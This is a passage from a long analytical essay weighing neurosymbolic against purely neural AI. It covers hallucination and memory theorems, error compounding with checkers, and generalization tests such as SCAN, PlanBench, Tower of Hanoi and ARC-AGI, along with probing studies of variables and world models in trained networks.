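Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share whose question is answered only once in the data, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a billion examples about birthdays, with s at 20 percent, the bound is 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, so the model must give a false date at least about 19 percent of the time.

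The theorem's importance depends on its assumptions. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound requires that no unseen statement be much more likely to be true than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without such an assumption, the bound weakens as the training data grows and eventually becomes vacuous. The assumption that models are calibrated matters more in practice. OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after reinforcement learning, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the models that people use. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had just the first stage. As a counterexample to general inevitability, they describe a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to anything else.

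That counterexample is symbolic, but a network that answered "I don't know" to everything would work equally well. A logic engine can't deduce a birthday it hasn't been given. A database can supply one, and Kalai and Vempala think their analysis justifies consulting a database while the model writes. For facts that follow rules, such as sums, they find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate. So the theorem gives no minimum error rate for arithmetic and logic, where symbolic components should help most.

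*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies how large a class of inputs a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it may abstain but never hallucinates. The obstacles it considers come from computability theory, which applies to every program, including symbolic ones. Kalai and colleagues focus more on incentives. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guessed would outscore one that abstained. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalizing errors to match, which changes the scoring but not the model's architecture. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a model that is exactly 90 percent sure has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 if it answers, the same as for abstaining.

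### The theorem about memory

Chiatti and colleagues base their conclusion on *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers memory systems that store items as vectors, score each one for similarity to a query, and accept those above a threshold. An example illustrates its result on false recall. Suppose a system has stored "bed", "rest" and "tired", and the vector for "sleep" is an average of theirs. The score, before any rescaling, is linear, so the score for "sleep" is the same average of the three scores. If all three pass the threshold, "sleep" passes too, although the system never stored it. A separate theorem shows that if similar items keep arriving indefinitely, the chance of retrieving any given old item falls to zero.

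Both proofs look sound for the systems they describe, but they don't support the conclusion that Chiatti and colleagues draw. Barman and colleagues' proof excludes systems that keep an exact record of what they have stored, and a language model has such a record in its context window, the text it is currently working from. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 24 standard word lists, it never identified the word missing from a list as present. A vector database did so for 58 percent of the missing words. Barman and colleagues call the model's success a workaround and regard the text in the window as a symbolic record. If it is, every transformer already has one without an added symbolic module.

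The paper reports that the same model's recall collapsed when the window held about 200 competing facts, but that is a measurement of one small model, not a consequence of the theorem. The theorem shows that the errors can't be zero but doesn't give their size. Plain keyword search avoided both forgetting and false recall, but its results agreed with those of a search by meaning on only 15.5 percent of queries. The authors declare a financial interest in Dynamis Labs, the company under whose name they published their code.

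### A hundred steps in a row

An argument associated with LeCun holds that language models are bound to fail on long outputs because they write one token at a time and any token may be wrong. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result, an output of n tokens is correct with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per token, a 100-token output is correct 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6 percent of the time.

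Now add a checker that catches 95 percent of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and gives the model one more try. A step can succeed at once, with probability 0.99, or it can fail, get caught and succeed on the retry:

$$0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.95 \times 0.99 = 0.999405$$

Raised to the power of 100, this gives 94.2 percent. The table varies the assumptions.

| Setup | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
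|---|---|---|
| No checker | 99% | 36.6% |
| Checker, retry succeeds 99% of the time | 99.94% | 94.2% |
| Checker, retry succeeds half the time | 99.48% | 59.1% |
| Checker, retry always repeats the mistake | 99% | 36.6% |
| No checker, but a model that errs a tenth as often | 99.9% | 90.5% |

Independence is least plausible for retries, because a model that has misunderstood the problem will probably misunderstand it again. In that case, the checker can block bad results but can't correct them.

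Steps may also depend on each other in ways that make the original figure too pessimistic. Suppose a model never errs on nine tasks in ten, which are easy, and gets each step right 90 percent of the time on the tenth. Its average accuracy per step is still 99 percent, but it completes about 90 percent of its tasks. A model can also recover from many mistakes by noticing them and going back. Writing one token at a time isn't a statistical flaw in itself because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, a series of next-token predictions can express any probability distribution over whole documents, including one without errors. They acknowledge that a transformer's computational limits might still lead it into a sentence that it can't finish truthfully.

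The calculation applies to any checker, symbolic or not. A second network or a human reviewer with the same catch rate would also give 94.2 percent. A compiler or proof checker has the advantage of being unlikely to share the model's errors, but it can only check what someone has stated formally.

### What exact symbolic reasoning costs

Symbolic reasoning has its own hardness results. The happiness example in De Smet and De Raedt's definition had three true-or-false symbols, so it needed a sum over only eight interpretations. With 100 symbols, there are about 10³⁰. Computing such a sum exactly is called weighted model counting. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, note that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Counting the solutions is at least as hard as finding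 out whether there are any. No known method computes these weighted sums quickly in every case.

Developers can compile the logic once into a circuit of additions and multiplications and reuse it whenever the probabilities change. Evaluation time is proportional to the circuit's size, which can grow exponentially with the number of symbols. Faster hardware shortens the computation but does not prevent this growth.

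The same sum is one answer to LeCun's objection that symbols are incompatible with training, because it replaces true or false with a probability. If the network in the example raises its estimate for coffee from 0.50 to 0.51, the probability that the sentence holds rises from 0.68 to 0.6864, and backpropagation can use that difference. Marra and colleagues therefore list the belief that the symbolic part must be differentiable among the field's misconceptions. Unfortunately, this solution requires counting, which is computationally demanding.

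These results describe worst cases, as do the limits on transformers, so taking one set more seriously than the other would be unfair. In practice, SAT solvers handle some problems with millions of variables. Some counting programs produce upper and lower bounds that tighten the longer they run, so a user who only needs to know that a risk is below 1 percent can stop once the upper bound falls below that.

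However, a faster computer won't fix a wrong specification. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. During training, it may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since stopping satisfies the rule either way. If developers then reuse those labels in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, the vehicle will satisfy its formal rules and still drive at people. The proof that the rules hold is correct, but it covers only the symbols, not whether the system assigns them correctly to camera images.

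### Which version a theorem establishes

None of these theorems establishes any of the three versions. The expressive-power results make the model version harder to defend, because they show that an ordinary design, slightly idealized, can represent exact operations over variables. A proof of the model version would have to show that training on any realistic amount of data fails to produce weights that implement these operations unless engineers build in the mechanism first. Neither Merrill and Sabharwal nor Kalai and colleagues attempt this.

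For the system version, the results show at most that some problems, when long enough, need more than a single pass, if the standard conjectures hold. Written steps meet that need. A reasoning model writes them without any tool, and a definition that counted them as symbols would again cover ordinary language models.

The checker calculation conditionally supports the claim that symbolic components are useful for trustworthy AI. A checker that caught 95 percent of errors would help a great deal on a 100-step task, provided the model could correct those errors. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would help nearly as much, and mathematics can't determine which would be cheaper to build.

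## Controlled tests of generalization to new problems

The model version depends on what training actually produces, which the theorems about transformers don't establish. Researchers can investigate this by excluding one kind of problem from a network's training and then checking whether the network can solve it. Many of the results that Marcus and his allies cite come from such tests.

### SCAN and the word "jump"

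*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best known of these tests. SCAN is a miniature language of 13 words in which each command stands for a sequence of actions, so "jump twice and run" means JUMP JUMP RUN. Its grammar yields 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and were then the usual design for machine translation. They trained the networks on some commands and tested them on the rest. The results depended on which commands they held back.

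| Commands held back from training | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All those needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The "jump" test is close to what Marcus means by an operation over a variable. The training data included "jump" only by itself, but included "run", "walk" and "look" in every kind of combination. Anyone who understands "run twice" and learns what "jump" means can follow "jump twice", but the network almost never could. It did much better with "turn left" because many other commands in the training data, such as "walk left", also include a left turn.

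Lake and Baroni considered whether the network failed because nothing in its training showed that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added a few commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3 percent with 8 added commands, 77.8 percent with 16, and 88.4 percent with 32. The network improved gradually, as one would expect if it was relying on resemblance to familiar commands, whereas a system that had learned the rule for "twice" would apply it to every verb at once.

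Later work made the test results harder to interpret but did not overturn the finding. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) showed that well-tuned networks with attention generalize to some degree, but also that simple models can score well on parts of SCAN without using composition in any interesting way, so a high score does not prove that a network has learned a rule. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules either. A review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), concluded that recurrent networks generalize in a fuzzy way, by similarity, as Marcus and the philosopher Jerry Fodor had conjectured.

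### Passing SCAN with a prompt

By 2022, a language model that had not been trained on SCAN could nearly solve its test with longer sequences. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) put worked examples in the prompt of code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Accuracy was 16.2 percent when the examples only spelled out the steps of each translation, and rose to 99.7 percent when the prompt also showed the model how to break up a command. For example, the model first broke "look around right thrice" into "look right", "look around right" and the full phrase, then translated these in order with its earlier answers included in the prompt.

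This test was easier in one important way, because the language model was given rules that the recurrent networks had to work out from thousands of SCAN commands. Zhou and colleagues wrote 14 translation examples meant to cover the meaning of every command, and the model had to apply the rules they showed. A script also expanded the model's shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, into LOOK LOOK, though the model could do this itself with 99.7 percent accuracy.

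The model didn't apply its instructions perfectly. A few of its 13 errors on SCAN came from treating "after" as "and". On another task, joining the last letters of the words in a list, its accuracy with the same method fell from 94 percent for four words to 74 percent for twelve. A program that did the same job would be equally accurate at any length.

### A standard network that learned to combine words

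Lake and Baroni gave the stronger reply to their own 2017 result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They used an ordinary transformer with no added symbolic components and changed only how they trained it. The transformer saw a long series of tiny languages instead of one, and each language gave its words new meanings. For each language, it received a few translated examples and a new instruction to translate. Memorizing meanings didn't help because they kept changing, so the network had to learn how to infer them from examples and combine them. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

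After training the network, Lake and Baroni froze its weights and gave it a test that 25 people also took. People produced exactly the right sequence 80.7 percent of the time and the network 82.4 percent. When the network always gave its most probable answer, instead of sampling from likely ones, its best version made no mistakes. In a separate experiment, the same approach cut the error rate on the "jump" test to below 1 percent.

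This result is awkward for the model version because a standard network acquired something very like variable binding from training alone. However, Lake and Baroni helped the network by shuffling the meanings of words during training on SCAN, which in effect taught it that one verb can stand in for another. The 2017 network could not have learned this from its training. Lake and Baroni's tests also covered new words and new combinations of words, but not new sentence structures.

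Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, think the claim of human-like ability is overstated. They compared 200 validation episodes with the 100,000 used in training, ignoring differences in labeling, and found that 179 reused a combination of operations from the training episodes. They also ran the published network ten times on every test question. Its accuracy in the three worst episodes was only 41, 52 and 54 percent. In the worst, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice"; the only example it had of the first word also contained the second.

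Some of the errors may be intentional, since Lake and Baroni trained the network to reproduce typical human mistakes, but that doesn't obviously explain why it mixes up two and three. Its uneven performance is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on such a network, because it fails half the time in some small languages even though its average is near the human level.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) gives two interpretations of the network's failures on kinds of task that were missing from its training. One is that people can go beyond anything they have practiced and the network can't. The other is that people also acquire this ability through learning, but over a longer period, so the network differs from them mainly in how much learning it has had. *Compositional-ARC* (2025), which applies the training method to abstract spatial puzzles, still calls it an open question whether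 language models are as systematic as people.

### Renamed and reworded problems

Researchers can't withhold the word "jump" from a language model trained on much of the internet. Instead, they test the model by taking familiar types of problems and changing details that shouldn't matter.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic questions from a popular benchmark into templates, with variables in place of names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. A solver that treats the numbers as variables should do equally well on every version. Most models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, but the accuracy of GPT-4o, one of the strongest, barely fell. Chance also causes some variation, typically about three points between sets of 100 questions for a model that is right 90 percent of the time.

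Adding an irrelevant remark to a question lowered accuracy much more, by as much as 65 points in a small model and by about 17 points in o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. This is a failure of reliability, but a symbolic solver probably would not have prevented it. The model makes the mistake when it turns the story into a sum, and a solver given the wrong sum would also return 185.

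PlanBench, which Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a better test of whether a model operates on variables. Its main task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, one block at a time. A disguised version has the same logic but gives the actions unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. A planning program solves both versions equally well because it does not use the meanings of the names.

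GPT-3 solved very few of even the ordinary problems. In 2024, the same research group reported that o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. Earlier language models had solved less than 5 percent of the disguised problems. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a respected planning program. Disguising the names still lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, but by less than in earlier studies.

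Belle and Marcus argue that replacing one symbol with another should make no difference to logical reasoning, so if models struggle with slight variations of familiar problems, a solver separate from the language model seems "unavoidable". They are right that the drop in performance with new names is revealing, since it means the models' planning relied on familiar words. But the model version depends on failures that persist as networks improve, and this drop has apparently been shrinking.

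### The Tower of Hanoi and *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most heated argument has been over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 and eight need 255.

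The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. This last finding matters most for the dispute about symbols, because a model given the method only has to carry out the steps.

Critics of the paper circulated a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Marcus writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that an AI model generated the reply, that it was full of errors, and that its human author meant it as a joke. Its arguments still need an answer, and one is plainly correct. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, a boat that holds three can't take six or more pairs across under the rules, so the models were marked as failing puzzles that have no solution. Those results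 should be thrown out, but the objection doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

Another argument, that the models ran out of tokens, holds for the largest puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, which would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens at just two tokens per move. But as Marcus pointed out at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed almost every time with eight disks. The eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, even at ten tokens per move.

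A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the collapse either. The same model solved the seven-disk puzzle in a little under 80 percent of attempts. Eight disks take about twice as many moves, so if errors were independent and the rate stayed the same, the model should have succeeded about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time. Either it made more errors per move as the puzzle grew, or it no longer attempted to write out every move.

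The critics' remaining argument is that the models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. The models can do this, and Song and colleagues reported that with tools such as an interpreter, reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty. This works well in practice, but the interpreter does the part that the network couldn't do reliably. The program also appears in many textbooks, so writing it is little evidence of generalization.

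Apple tested models from early 2025, and their limit of seven or eight disks may not hold for models from late 2026. A useful rerun would switch off the tools, allow ample output and record where the first wrong move occurs.

### A robot with a planner

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, February 2026), a study from Tufts University, compared a hybrid system with π0 on a simulated robot version of the Tower of Hanoi, using numbered blocks instead of disks and marked areas on a table instead of pegs. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written command and outputs movements for a robot arm. The hybrid solved the three-block puzzle 95 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the better of two versions of π0. On a four-block puzzle that neither system had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and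 π0 never did.

Marcus took this as support for both the Apple paper and neurosymbolic AI. He wrote that the neural models worked fine on small versions of the puzzle and broke down as it grew, but they solved the smallest version only 34 percent of the time. The results for moving a single block help explain this low rate. The three-block puzzle takes seven moves, so if moves succeed or fail independently, the expected success rate is the single-move rate raised to the seventh power.

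| System | One move | Three blocks, expected | Three blocks, measured | Four blocks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 99% | 93% | 95% | 78% |
| π0 with the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" | 87% | 38% | 34% | 0% |
| π0 given each step of the correct plan | 59.6% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The expected and measured figures are close, so the hybrid's lead on three blocks could come almost entirely from a steadier grip. The calculation is crude, because π0's failures clustered early in the puzzle instead of spreading evenly over the moves. But Duggan and colleagues also attribute the failures mainly to poor execution, with the arm repeatedly missing its target. The version of π0 in the last row received an optimal plan, one instruction at a time, and still never finished, so a lack of planning can't explain its failure.

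The four-block puzzle is better evidence about generalization. With three blocks, the first move puts the top block on the right, but with four it has to go in the middle. Both versions of π0 seemed to repeat the three-block routine, even the one told to use the middle. The hybrid worked out a new plan and mostly succeeded in carrying it out.

The hybrid also received a good deal of help. It learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking, and nobody wrote the puzzle's rules into it, but people had labeled the transitions between states in those demonstrations, and a solver turned the labels into a symbolic description of the possible moves. A separately trained detector located the blocks, a conventional planning program found the sequence of moves, and the user specified the start and the goal in symbols. Each movement skill received data only on the objects relevant to the current step. π0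 had 300 demonstrations and extensive earlier training on other robot tasks, but no labels showing which transitions were allowed.

Duggan and colleagues also may not have trained π0 well, because they kept a default setting in its training software that was intended for a different data format. They say switching it off didn't change the overall pattern.

The experiment is a reasonable comparison of two complete systems for one structured job. It can't measure what the symbolic planner contributed, because the systems also differed in their vision, movement skills and training data. A cleaner experiment would keep the hybrid's movement skills and change only the source of the plan. Duggan and colleagues came close to this by asking GPT-5 to plan from pictures of the start and the goal. It gave an optimal plan in 84 percent of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest. If the hybrid's movement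 skills had followed those plans, the success rate on three blocks might have been around 0.84 × 0.95, or 80 percent. The conventional planner would still do better, but by 15 percentage points instead of 61.

The savings in training time and energy are probably the best argument for the hybrid. Its training took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules, while the better version of π0 took more than a day and a half and 68.5 megajoules. Matthias Scheutz, the study's senior researcher, explains in Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* that rules limit how much trial and error the system needs. This supports the claim that symbolic components are useful for tasks with clear rules and a small set of objects, although the figures leave out the time people spent on labeling. Marcus concedes that the hybrid is "purpose-built" and that he would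 prefer a general system that could work out what each situation requires.

The combination of network and planner also did better in a broader experiment. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks for the few facts that matter to a household task and writes them as a formal planning problem, which a symbolic search then solves. This approach succeeded in 94.5 to 99.5 percent of tasks in one simulated home, VirtualHome, and 90.3 to 97.8 percent in another, ALFWorld. Small models that worked this way were more reliable than much larger ones that had to see, remember, plan and act all at once. Here too, the hybrid had an advantage besides its search method, because it worked with an explicit description of what each action does, while the other models had to infer this.

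That kind of knowledge helps only where it is true. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi still hold when a fifth disk is added, but the assumption that drawers open easily may fail in a kitchen where one sticks. Marra and colleagues cite hybrids that trained on short additions and then solved longer ones, or trained on a few Hanoi disks and then handled more. They still present better generalization from symbolic structure as a hypothesis, and they call for tests of how much the benefit depends on the encoded knowledge being valid in the new setting.

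### ARC-AGI and the two harnesses

The longest series of tests with deliberately unfamiliar problems is ARC-AGI, which grew out of work that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The designers keep some puzzles secret so that a model can't have memorized the answers to them.

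The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3 percent in 2025 to above 90 percent in 2026, so critics can no longer cite these puzzles as something that systems built on language models can't do. But the scores don't show how the systems solve the puzzles, or how much their developers trained them on similar ones. Such training would improve results by widening the training distribution, and would leave open how well the systems perform outside it.

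ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments. Nobody tells the system the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by acting. People can solve all the environments, but the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent when the benchmark was released. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

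Both scores date from the same day and belong to the same model, so the 37-point difference comes from the software around it, the harness. Over a long series of actions, a model accumulates more observations than it can use well, and a harness can affect which of them remain in the model's input. The 99.9 percent score therefore measures the model and harness together. The lower score also reflects a harness, the standard one, but it is better for comparing models.

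This gap is good evidence that engineering outside the model can matter a lot. Whether it counts in favor of symbols depends on what the extra features do. They qualify as symbolic components under the system version if they keep an explicit record of the environment's rules or check a planned action against that record, but not if they only drop old messages or have a network summarize them. Changes of model had a larger influence than the harness over these six months, because the best score on the foundation's like-for-like measure rose by about 62 points as one model replaced another.

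## Studies of variables and world models inside trained networks

Researchers have found parts inside several trained networks that correspond to variables and operations. Marcus had said that this result would be a victory for both sides. But the structure is approximate, and a network that has it can still fail to use it.

### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes an input, its units produce numbers called activations. In probing, researchers train a small separate classifier to predict some property from these numbers, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied. If the classifier works on new inputs, the activations contain that information. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running and check whether its output changes as they predicted.

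Only an intervention shows that the network uses the information a probe finds. The probe may pick up a by-product that has no influence on the network's answer, just as a mechanic can judge an engine's speed from its sound even though the sound doesn't control the engine.

An early example is Othello-GPT, a GPT-style network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict the next move in Othello, a board game in which a move flips some of the opponent's discs. The network saw only lists of earlier moves, not the board or the rules. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they report that it nevertheless represented the board internally and that this representation causally affected its predictions. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler description of the representation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).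 The network marks each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" rather than black, white or empty, and adding a suitable vector to its activations is enough to control its behavior. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy.

The robustness of the result depends on the training games. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) forced unexpected moves on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on artificially generated games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship games probably cover too narrow a range of positions for a network to learn the whole game from them.

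### Variables that nobody built in

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on programs of 17 lines. The first 16 lines each set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and the last line names the letter whose value the network must give. If the program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, and the last line names w, the answer is 2. The network has to follow a chain of up to four such steps and ignore the lines outside that chain.

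At first, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it got about 12 percent of programs right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 percent, mostly because it gave the digit from the first or second line, a shortcut that often works because long chains tend to start near the top. Much later in training, it got more than 99.9 percent of programs it had not seen right.

To find out how, Wu and colleagues ran the network on pairs of programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain. They copied activations from one run into the other and noted where this changed the answer. Attention heads, the separate units that carry out a layer's attention, moved the digit along the chain from line to line, roughly one layer per step. Digits and letter names occupied separate small regions of the activations. Swapping only those regions produced the predicted answer 92 percent of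 the time for digits and 87 percent for names.

This is variable binding by Marcus's definition, and the network learned it in training. But the test programs had the same format and the same range of chain lengths as the training programs, so the result is little evidence of how the network behaves outside the training distribution. The mechanism also appears to need another layer for each step, so a 12-layer network could not follow a chain of fifty steps this way in one pass. The network also usually still uses its old shortcut of taking the answer directly from the first line when it is there.

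Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta. Their task closely resembles the one Marcus gave babies in 1999. The model sees two groups of three words that share a pattern, such as "lamp cup lamp" and "river two river", followed by "moss pen", and should supply "moss". The words are random, so familiar associations between them don't help. The model was right 95 percent of the time.

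Yang and colleagues describe three steps. Some attention heads in the early layers represent each word by its role in the pattern and drop most of the information about the word itself. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Later heads find the word that has the predicted role in the current group.

The interventions used pairs of prompts containing groups like "cup lamp cup" and "lamp cup cup". Both groups end in "cup", which repeats the first word in one group and the second word in the other. Copying the activity of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer that fit the other pattern. When Yang and colleagues switched off heads in order of their influence, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least influential heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off nearly all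 of them to get the same effect. These experiments used sets of only 20 prompts, though the effects were large.

A few lines of ordinary code would solve this task every time, whereas the model gets about one problem in twenty wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the model's representations of roles still contain traces of the particular words, which they suggest could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. These traces would also be consistent with the drop in planning scores when researchers rename the actions.

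*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) follows this up by training networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks with small vocabularies and few rules in their training data first relied on simple word statistics, and developed the symbolic mechanism only after further training. Architectural features that might favor the mechanism did not affect whether it appeared. At least for this task, this is evidence against the model version, because varied data and long training produced a mechanism that engineers were supposed to have to build in. Attention could still count as a built-in mechanism because, as Yang and colleagues note, it separates the information used to find an item from the information it returns, much as a computer's memory separates addresses from contents.

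### What approximate symbols are

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports symbolic structure across a wide range of models, in the form of tensor product representations, an idea that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published in 1990. Each role and each item that fills a role has its own vector. To store "dogs chase cats", the network combines "dogs" with the role of chaser and "cats" with the role of chased, and adds the results:

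$$T = f_{\text{dogs}} \otimes r_{\text{chaser}} + f_{\text{cats}} \otimes r_{\text{chased}}$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of numbers. Multiplying the grid by the chaser vector recovers whatever fills that role:

$$T\,r_{\text{chaser}} = f_{\text{dogs}}\,(r_{\text{chaser}} \cdot r_{\text{chaser}}) + f_{\text{cats}}\,(r_{\text{chased}} \cdot r_{\text{chaser}})$$

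If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the first product in brackets is 1 and the second is 0, so the result is exactly "dogs". If the roles overlap slightly and the second product is 0.1, the result is "dogs" plus a tenth of "cats". A later layer will usually still treat this as "dogs", but it may not if there is enough overlap or noise. The paper finds that networks implement symbol systems only approximately. It therefore rejects both the view that successful networks simply are symbol systems and the view that science can do without symbols.

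Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, take a similar position about human minds. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the process by which it solves it. They argue that logic and grammar describe the problem, while neural networks increasingly explain how minds approximate the solution. People's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly used to be evidence for symbols in the process, but it no longer favors symbols because networks now do these things too. They also stress that networks acquire these abilities from data that symbolic systems generate, such as language, mathematics and computer code.

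Griffiths and colleagues say they are not claiming that AI systems match people in coherence or truthfulness, and they note that a misspelling or a change of tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request. Their argument weakens the case for building symbols into a model. It leaves open whether the wider system needs symbolic components, because if a network only approximates a set of rules, adding a program that executes them exactly may still help.

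These findings also come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Interventions require access to activations, which outside researchers have only for models whose developers publish the weights.

### A map of Manhattan

The best-known evidence against learned world models comes from a study of taxi routes. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions through Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a series of compass moves. The training data included no map. For new pairs of start and destination, the models produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time.

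But valid moves are weak evidence of a map. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. It has no information about the board, but columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues used a stricter test. They took two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. Even the best model passed only about half the time. The map they reconstructed from its routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

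They also simulated detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Models trained on random walks handled these detours far better than those trained on sensible routes. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of models trained on the same three kinds of route. The last two columns of the table give their results.

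| Training routes | Valid with 10% of turns replaced | Valid with 75% replaced | Intersections that the activations reliably identify | Streets recovered from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 6% | 0% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 4% | 0% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 100% | 51% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The model trained on random walks has a map and uses it. Beckmann and colleagues placed the taxi one move from its destination, then edited the model's activations to change the taxi's represented position to another intersection, also one move away. The model chose the right move for the new position in 93 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent when the edit used random intersections.

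Its illegal moves have another cause. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections with vectors of 1,600 numbers, so their patterns overlap. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another one can become stronger. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, the share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

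If they are right, the 2024 conclusion holds for the two models trained on sensible routes but not for the one trained on random walks. This supports the idea that training can produce a world model, but it is less encouraging for anyone who wants to depend on one. A conventional route planner stores its position separately from the map, so similar intersections don't cause it to lose its place.

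### Orbits without gravity

A network might also learn a world model that works for one task and is useless for the next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go. Its predictions were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

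$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

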